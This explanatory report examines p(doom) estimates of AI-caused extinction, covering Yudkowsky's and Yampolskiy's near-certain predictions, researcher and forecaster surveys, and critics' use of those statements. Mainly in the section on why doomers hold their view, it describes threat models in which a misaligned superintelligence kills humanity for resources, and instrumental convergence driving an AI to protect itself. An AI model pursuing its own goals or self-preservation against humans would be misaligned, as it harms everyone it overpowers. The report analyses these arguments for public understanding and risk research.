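# Public near-certainty of AI doom and its use to dismiss AI risk

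## What is p(doom), and who has said that doom is nearly certain?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. People who debate this risk often give their estimate of it as a single figure, called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Most AI researchers who give a figure put it well below 50%. A few advocates of AI safety, most famously the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have said publicly that doom is close to certain on the world's present course. Critics have used those statements to portray all concern about AI risk as irrational or as a new apocalyptic religion. How fair that is depends partly on what the figure means and exactly what these people predicted, and short quotations tend to leave out the conditions they attached.

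For years, only a small group of people used the term p(doom). It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction, and that their estimates include 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more.

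### What the number measures

A p(doom) is a degree of belief. It cannot rest on a record of past cases, as a car insurer's figures do, because nobody can count how often civilisations survive building advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was harsher, asking why people who cannot keep all the considerations in their heads don't just make up a number.

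That complaint is fair when someone defends the difference between 12 and 15 per cent, but it is much weaker when the difference is between 10 and 99 per cent, because people who hold those two beliefs expect opposite outcomes. The bigger problem is that two people can give the same figure and mean different things by it. Even one person can have two figures. Hinton has put his own impression above 50 per cent, and arrives at 10 to 20 per cent only after allowing for what others think.

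Some of the confusion is about what counts as doom. Scribner noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined it as extinction alone. So did the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, and his reasoning depends on that definition. He calculated that cutting the probability by 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is a thousandth of the world's population. That calculation doesn't apply to a future in which everybody survives but machines make the decisions.

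In the broad sense, which covers everyone who has called doom nearly certain, p(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. The narrow sense counts only extinction, so the broad figure can never be lower. Someone who gives 10 per cent to extinction and another 15 per cent to survival without control has a p(doom) of 10 per cent in the narrow sense and 25 per cent in the broad sense. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objected to this ambiguity. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the thing exposed to it and how vulnerable that thing is, and he asked which outcomes are supposed to be "similarly" bad to extinction, a good question that few people who quote a p(doom) answer.

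The period an estimate covers matters at least as much. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk quoted him correctly but then restated this as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, instead gave 50 per cent over "an undefined time period", in a statement included in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such estimates.

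A p(doom) figure depends heavily on the period it covers. If the risk were a steady 10 per cent per decade, the chance of getting through ten decades would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so p(doom) for the century would be about 65 per cent. A steady risk is a crude assumption, since most people expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman AI. Still, figures for a decade and for a century are not directly comparable, and lists of p(doom) figures regularly print them side by side.

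Then there is the condition. Many of the most alarming estimates are conditional: they hold only if something else happens first, usually that somebody builds superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task. To get from a conditional estimate to an overall one, you have to multiply by the chance that the condition comes true, and then add the risk from the cases where it does not:

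p(doom) = p(doom if built) × p(built) + p(doom if not built) × p(not built)

A person might put the chance of doom at 95 per cent if anyone builds superintelligence, and the chance that anyone builds it at 60 per cent. Together these give a 57 per cent chance of doom from superintelligence (0.95 × 0.60). If AI carries a 2 per cent risk of doom when nobody builds superintelligence, that adds less than one percentage point (0.02 × 0.40). This person can sincerely say "if we build it, we will almost certainly all die" and have a p(doom) of about 58 per cent.

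If the same person comes to believe that governments will probably stop the project, and lowers the chance of building superintelligence to 20 per cent, the chance of doom by the main route falls to 19 per cent, even though the person thinks superintelligence is just as dangerous as before. A second person could reach the same 19 per cent by thinking superintelligence 95 per cent likely to be built and only 20 per cent likely to be fatal. The first person thinks that nearly everything depends on not building it, while the second might reasonably want to build it carefully.

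### The near-certain statements

In this report, an estimate is near-certain if it is about 80 per cent or more, or if the speaker treats doom as the expected outcome without giving a figure. A moderate estimate is between about 5 and 35 per cent. The near-certain group is small, and Yudkowsky made most of its famous statements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked for about two decades on alignment, the problem of building an AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. On 1 April 2022 he published a post on LessWrong, the discussion forum he started, with a title announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since "survival is unattainable", people should help humanity to die with slightly more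 dignity. He rated the chance of survival so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". His forecast had no real condition attached, because he took it for granted that some laboratory would build the fatal system. He thought that if two leading companies held back, a third would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he meant it. A colleague at MIRI explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and an answer near the end about April Fool's Day were jokes, and that the rest was his honest view, though the zeros were not strictly literal. The zeros are also less absurd than they look because Yudkowsky measured dignity in the log odds of survival, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Someone who raises humanity's chances from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent barely changes the probability but roughly doubles the odds, and so gains about one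 bit of dignity. He therefore advised people to keep working. Not everyone at MIRI shared his number. When a colleague had polled its researchers about a year before, five replied, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 66 to 98 per cent.

In February 2023 Yudkowsky repeated the same view on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He said that ChatGPT itself posed no such danger and that his prediction concerned superintelligence. When the hosts asked what a good outcome would look like, he answered, "It looks like me being wrong." He saw no hopeful outcomes "on-model", meaning that his own understanding of the problem did not lead him to expect any. He also made a prediction that events could in principle contradict, which was that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. He gave no firm date, saying that it could be three years or fifteen and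 that he had trouble seeing it take fifty.

The best-known statement came a month later, in an essay Yudkowsky wrote for TIME on 29 March 2023. He wrote that he and many other researchers expected the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like ..." to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote possibility. His prediction of extinction was explicitly conditional, since he allowed that people might survive if they had the preparation and scientific understanding that he thought were missing.

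Quotations of the essay often drop that condition, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to make much difference. The day after publication, he told The Lunar Society, a podcast, that he had thought governments very unlikely to act until friends reported that people outside the technology industry reacted differently. In a clarifying note to the TIME essay on 31 March, he wrote, "I expect that we all die." In 2023 his overall estimate was near certainty, as his conditional estimate was, because he thought it unlikely that anyone would stop.

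Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is usually cited for the highest p(doom) in circulation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, that number comes mostly from the host. Fridman introduced his guest as someone whose p(doom) was "99.99 and many more nines percent". When he asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy then argued, without giving a figure, that to be safe, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made with no bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. Business Insider reported the exchange as an estimate of 99.9 per cent within the next hundred years.

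A 99.9 per cent chance over a century is about 50 per cent per decade at a steady rate, which is still frightening but sounds rather different. Yampolskiy's prediction was also conditional ("If we create general superintelligences"), and the bad outcomes he had in mind included universal death, a world of suffering in which everyone wishes they were dead, and a future in which humans are safe but live "like animals in a zoo". Anyone who cites 99.99 per cent as his forecast of extinction has probably left out the condition and narrowed the outcome.

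Daniel Kokotajlo is a borderline case. He left the AI company OpenAI, became a public critic of it, and now runs the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. The New York Times columnist Douthat (2025) interviewed him at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes his 2023 statement that "AI doom is 70% likely". Later lists of p(doom) figures give him 70 to 80 per cent, and the 80 that people sometimes attribute to him is the top of that range. The same lists put Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, above 80 per cent, and the AI researcher Connor Leahy at 90 or more.

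In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's whole claim, with "it" meaning superintelligence made with anything like present methods and understanding. The claim is conditional and includes no probability, so a reader could accept it fully and still have a low p(doom) if they expected nobody to build superintelligence.

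### Why they think so, and whether they think it avoidable

The argument for near-certain doom starts with how AI is trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and nobody knows how to ensure what goals it will have once it is far more capable and in new situations. Yudkowsky often compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with goals of its own could kill people without hating them, because they and the things they live on are made of material it could use for something else. Humans could not expect to win the resulting contest, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure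 would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky does not find uncertainty reassuring either, because people who misunderstand how a rocket works do not usually find that it flies better than they expected. He regards disaster as the default because he thinks survival requires several things that nobody currently knows how to do, while companies race ahead.

The probability of doom depends heavily on the claim about the first try. If developers can learn what they need to know about stronger systems from failures in weaker ones, alignment looks more like ordinary engineering and the probability is much lower. Yudkowsky thinks those lessons will be misleading, because a method can work on an AI that cannot overpower anyone and fail on one that can. On Bankless, he named Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, as the person with a coherent technical view who disagreed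 with him. Someone who accepts most steps of the argument but is unsure about two or three can still arrive at 20 per cent.

Yampolskiy's reasoning differs from Yudkowsky's and is in one way more pessimistic. He holds that controlling something smarter than humans indefinitely is impossible in principle, like perpetual motion, so more time and money for safety research would not help. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is solvable and that humanity could work it out with fifty years and unlimited retries.

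Both nevertheless call doom avoidable, because people could decline to build superintelligence. "The only way to win this game is not to play it," Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast. In February 2023 Yudkowsky still said that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, but by May 2024 his institute, MIRI, had moved its priority from technical research to policy and communications. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late", which suggests that MIRI does not consider the outcome fixed. Kokotajlo's figure leaves a 20 to 30 per cent chance of avoiding doom even without the condition that people decline to build superintelligence.

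None of this has brought the estimates down much. In April 2026 Yampolskiy told the hosts of Triggernometry (2026), a British interview show, that if AI systems go from human level to superhuman level "we are done". When one host proposed to accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone within ten years, Yampolskiy answered, "Let's not accept it," and recommended building narrow tools for particular problems such as cancer. Scribner still listed him at 99.99 per cent in September 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's fullest recent statement is their 2025 book, which keeps both the prediction and the condition of 2023. The two may not be equally gloomy. A participant in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* suggested that Soares would be less surprised than Yudkowsky by a breakthrough in alignment, and that some others at the institute were much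 more optimistic than Soares. It is less clear what number Kokotajlo would give in late 2026.

### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" is the common label for all these people, and it is mostly an insult. In its strictest sense, it means someone who thinks doom is likely. The Bankless hosts used it in this sense when they told Yudkowsky, after his interview, that some listeners were dismissing his view as "Doomerism". People in the field also use milder forms of the word without meaning any insult, saying that they feel "doomy" or that a colleague is "doomier" than they are.

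A second use concerns attitude. Some readers who complained of doomerism in response to the 2022 post "Death with Dignity" meant despair, the state of a person who has stopped trying. By that standard, someone who gives humanity a 2 per cent chance and works every day to make it 3 is not a doomer, but someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent and has given up is.

In public argument, "doomer" often also covers anyone who thinks that AI might cause a catastrophe and that governments or companies should act on the possibility. Hinton and Yampolskiy are both doomers in this sense, although Hinton puts the probability of doom at only 10 to 20 per cent.

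## What probabilities do polled AI researchers and forecasters give?

Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy are famous partly because their estimates are so high, which makes them a poor guide to what most people in AI think. In the best-known large survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent put the probability of doom at about 5 per cent, although individual answers varied enormously. Forecasters with good track records gave less than 1 per cent, and people who work professionally on existential risk gave about 25 per cent.

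### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most arguments about expert opinion refer to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest, with 2,778 respondents. The 2024 round had 1,580 and was published in 2026.

For the 2023 round of their survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation kept the topic vague and did not mention risk. The team offered everyone $50 because doing so had raised the response rate in a pilot. About 15 per cent took part, and 95 per cent of those finished.

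Nearly all respondents gave a probability for something like extinction twice. In one question, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their estimates are conditional on that. They divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the broad sense of p(doom). It had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

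| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines that beat humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

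Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

The highest median in the table, 10 per cent for extinction through losing control of AI, looks illogical. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be a more likely cause than AI in general, for which the median was 5 per cent. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but random groups of this size should hold similar views. The two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once more than half of them give at least 10 per cent. That share was 47 per cent in one group and 51 per cent in the other.

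Some 68 per cent of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Grace's team also asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can evidently think these concerns come largely from misunderstanding and still give catastrophe a 5 per cent chance.

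### Could a few near-certain respondents explain the result?

A handful of people who share Yudkowsky's views could pull up some of these numbers but not others.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 per cent. The median is 5, the midpoint of the two middle answers. The mean is 17.3, the total of 173 divided by ten. If the near-certain respondent who answered 90 drops out, the median is still 5, but the mean falls by almost half, to 9.2. The share giving at least 10 per cent falls from four in ten to three in nine.

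The published ESPAI figures allow a similar check on the real survey. The mean probability given for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent. Of the respondents, 38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, and a further 20 per cent gave at least 5. If they all gave the lowest answer consistent with these figures, they would account for 4.8 points of the mean (0.38 × 10 + 0.20 × 5), leaving 4.2 points. Every 1 per cent of respondents who said 80 instead of 10 would add another 0.7 points, so at most about 6 per cent can have given a near-certain estimate. The true share is probably well below that, since many of the others must have given more than the minimum. If that 6 per cent were excluded, about 55 per cent of the remaining respondents would still have given 5 per cent or more, so the median would still be 5.

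The median can stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent, but the median was 5 per cent in both years, as it had been in 2016. The median also ignores how high the high answers are, so someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean as their own estimate.

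### Forecasters and safety specialists

ESPAI's respondents know a lot about AI but have no special skill in prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to Grace and colleagues' summary of the results, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in AI gave 3 per cent, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2 per cent, and 15 general experts on existential risk gave 4.75 per cent.

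Some of the gap between 0.38 per cent and ESPAI's 5 per cent comes from the question, since the tournament counted only literal extinction and stopped at 2100. But definitions are unlikely to explain all of it, because the tournament's AI specialists were estimating the same thing as the superforecasters and gave a median about eight times as high. That ratio is imprecise, though, because the expert groups were small and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI specialists' median ran from about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

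People who work on existential risk professionally give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 per cent, and the range was 5 to 95. Only nine people gave 70 per cent or more, so near-certainty is a minority view even in this group.

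The question at the summit was about extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI, so the answers may include some risk from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

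The bigger limitation is that anyone who thought the risk negligible was unlikely to have taken up this work, let alone been invited. Some readers of the results also complained that the guest list favoured one circle within the field, and they listed the people around MIRI as a separate circle. The 25 per cent figure reflects what committed safety advocates believe, and it shows that a typical advocate gives a much lower probability than Yudkowsky does. It is not evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

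### Surveys that measure something else

Several recent surveys cover AI catastrophe without measuring p(doom), and they are easy to misquote. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Despite the title, the published results are levels of agreement with statements, not probabilities. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated".

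Those two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent if, for example, a respondent puts the risk at 5 per cent but often hears others put it at 99 per cent.

Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could just as well run the other way, because people already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship,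 during which Field ran the project.

Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe, something like a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Reporting this as "experts see a 10 per cent chance of AI doom by 2030" confuses a terrible but survivable event with the end of humanity.

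*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This policy preference does not translate into a p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent might want to slow down because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent might oppose slowing down because they fear a less careful country would take the lead.

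Opinion has moved a good deal if the two surveys' samples are comparable, which depends partly on how the newer survey's respondents were recruited. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, 39 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent no change. But that question covered AI progress as a whole, and a researcher might want faster progress in medical imaging and a halt to the largest general models.

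### Why so few researchers name existential risk as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey whose headline result seems to refute ESPAI. Only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part, without payment, and analysed 4,260 responses.

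They got this figure by sorting 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent. Malicious use was the largest category at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). The team presented the result to a wider audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

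That conclusion does not follow, because the UCL team asked people for their greatest worry, while Grace's team asked how likely a particular outcome is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may well worry more about deepfakes, which are already here and getting worse. Even if every respondent to the UCL survey had a p(doom) of 5 per cent, the share who named existential risk as their main worry could still be 3 per cent, or even zero.

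ESPAI contains evidence that researchers combine the two attitudes. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh by the share of people who chose "extreme concern". The same survey's respondents gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. If ESPAI had asked them for one main worry, the result might have looked much like UCL's.

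The 3 per cent also depends on how the UCL team defined its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately from existential risk, although many safety researchers would regard all three as parts of one problem. The three total at most 8.4 per cent, and probably less because one answer can fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about the use of AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) to show that nearly a quarter of responses concerned what people do with the technology. Grouping the existential worries in the same way would have made them look less marginal, though still a small minority.

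The survey does show that existential risk is not the main concern of most AI researchers, and it is good evidence against the claim that the field lives in fear of extinction. In a separate question, 87 per cent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9 per cent said that the risks are greater. Tech Brew (2025) quoted the team's complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the wide range of views among researchers. That complaint also fits ESPAI's results, since almost nobody in that survey can have held the near-certain views that get the most attention.

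### Objections to ESPAI

ESPAI has attracted more criticism than the other surveys, largely because its results produced alarming headlines in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarmism. Grace answered the main criticisms of her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

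She largely agrees with the critics on one point, which is that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction. The questions either combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" or offered it as just one example of an extremely bad outcome. She thinks extinction may be a small part of the figure, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. "A 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity" therefore overstates what the survey found, though the result is still a p(doom) in the broad sense.

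O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey has a focus on existential risk. (Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI safety. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone.)

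Grace answers the complaint about probabilities in two ways. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses are enough to show that this is false. Second, governments have to act on some view of the future, and without thousands of explicit guesses they would rely on the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. These are good reasons to run the survey, but they don't make the 5 per cent figure a measurement of the risk. Grace herself says that people should treat the numbers as rough estimates and respond with more careful analysis.

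The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two events are almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. Opinions that shift this much with wording and news cannot be very precise.

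An experiment linked to the forecasting tournament produced a far larger effect. Researchers gave one group of college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If ESPAI's respondents resemble those graduates, the 5 per cent might largely reflect the scale people have in mind when asked for a percentage.

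AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5, and that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more, which is far from a tiny fraction. This doesn't address the possibility that people may have no settled number in mind until the question suggests a range. Grace has better evidence that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If 5 per cent were an artefact of the question format that more thought would correct, their estimates should be lower. The format effect has also appeared only once so far, in people without much training in mathematics or AI.

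ESPAI's response rate was 15 per cent, so its results could mislead if worried researchers were keener to answer. That rate is respectable for such a survey. The UCL team gives its own rate as 7.6 per cent, which counts everybody who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses the team analysed. The 7.6 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, because ESPAI's rate also counts everybody who gave any answer. ESPAI's rate is about twice that, but this does not rule out bias.

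The median answer on extremely bad outcomes is less secure than its stability over the years makes it look, because the researchers who didn't respond may hold different views. Among respondents, 58 per cent gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. If fewer than about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 per cent. A gap of ten percentage points between the two groups is quite possible, and the true median could easily be 2 or 3 per cent. An earlier survey with the same wording, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2 per cent in 2019, when 524 of 2,652 invited researchers took part.

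Grace has several reasons to think that the bias is small. Most people could not have known from the invitation that extinction would come up, and hardly anyone quit the survey when it did. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers made up at most roughly a tenth of the sample. Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. This group contains no safety enthusiasts, and its median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent.

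Some sceptics do skip the survey on purpose, so the bias Grace's critics suspect does exist. In the 2024 round, Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked the likely consequences of such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people are far too few to estimate anything from.

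The strongest objection to the 5 per cent estimate is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict its effects. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and note that experts in many subjects have forecast badly. They hope that errors partly cancel out in a large group, as they do when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. That works only if the errors are independent, and researchers who read the same papers and news probably make many of the same mistakes.

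Anyone who trusts superforecasters more should hold a much lower p(doom) than 5 per cent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events settled within months or a few years, which let them learn from their errors, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. Their estimates also date from 2022 and cover only extinction. Even their 0.38 per cent, though far lower than Yudkowsky's probability, is about one chance in 260 that AI kills everyone this century, which is far higher than the risks people accept from aircraft or nuclear power stations.

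## How have critics used the near-certain statements?

Critics relied on near-certain predictions of doom mostly in 2023, in the months after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay. A reporter read a line from it aloud at the White House, and several prominent people in technology used it to portray worry about AI as a religion or a cult. The best-known attacks of 2025 and 2026 came from two White House officials, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, and from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In those attacks, they objected to "doomer" stories in general or to forecasts of how soon very powerful AI would arrive, and they quoted nobody who thinks doom is nearly certain.

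Critics often quote the most extreme speaker as if he were typical. They also drop the condition from estimates, so that "everyone will die if anyone builds this" becomes "everyone will die". They use "doomer" both for people who put the risk at 10 per cent and for people who put it at 99, so an objection to near-certainty gets used against people who are far from certain. Many attribute somebody's belief in doom to fear, income or a need to belong, instead of answering the reasons they give. When the only evidence for a risk is that experts are worried, it is sensible to ask what they gain by saying so. But once somebody has set out an argument, their motives can't show which step is wrong.

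### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, the day after the essay appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about AI. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of a new open letter wanted. The letter, from a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Jean-Pierre pointed to principles that the administration had published the previous October.

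Doocy then said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development. He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and that the administration had seen the letter.

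The exchange was milder than officials laughing at human extinction. The laughter followed Doocy's deadpan understatement, nobody said the prediction was false, and Jean-Pierre added a moment later that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". But she avoided the question. Both of her replies were about the letter, and Yudkowsky had written his essay because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

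Yudkowsky's prediction was conditional on building superhuman AI, while Doocy's question was about AI development in general, though for Yudkowsky the two were nearly the same. Journalists then cut the condition further. The Independent ran a report by Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, whose headline ended with Yudkowsky's prediction but mentioned neither a pause nor superhuman AI. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse", so the near-certain statement became a joke without any critic having argued against it.

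### The first responses to the TIME essay

Others did argue against it, or at least attack it. In April 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the media cover technology, gathered several of their responses in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*.

Yudkowsky's policy outraged Weiss-Blatt more than his prediction did. His essay called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, which governments would enforce even by bombing a data centre that broke it. He also wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt shortened the proposal to "data centers should be bombed" and wrote that "we have officially reached the height of hysteria". Her summary leaves out the ban that the bombing was meant to enforce. Still, people may reasonably be appalled by a proposal that accepts some risk of nuclear war, and this one only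 makes sense to someone who is nearly sure that everybody will otherwise die. In that way, Yudkowsky's near-certainty gave his critics their best material.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical". He wrote that AI doomism was becoming indistinguishable from "an apocalyptic religion", with prophecies about "an omnipotent entity that doesn't actually exist". Yudkowsky's prediction is about a system that nobody has built yet, so that last phrase is not an objection to it.

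LeCun has also argued, in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that animals try to dominate one another because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI has no such history. People on Yudkowsky's side reply that instrumental convergence would lead a capable system to protect itself even without an instinct. The comparison with religion, even if sound, doesn't settle this disagreement about how AI would behave.

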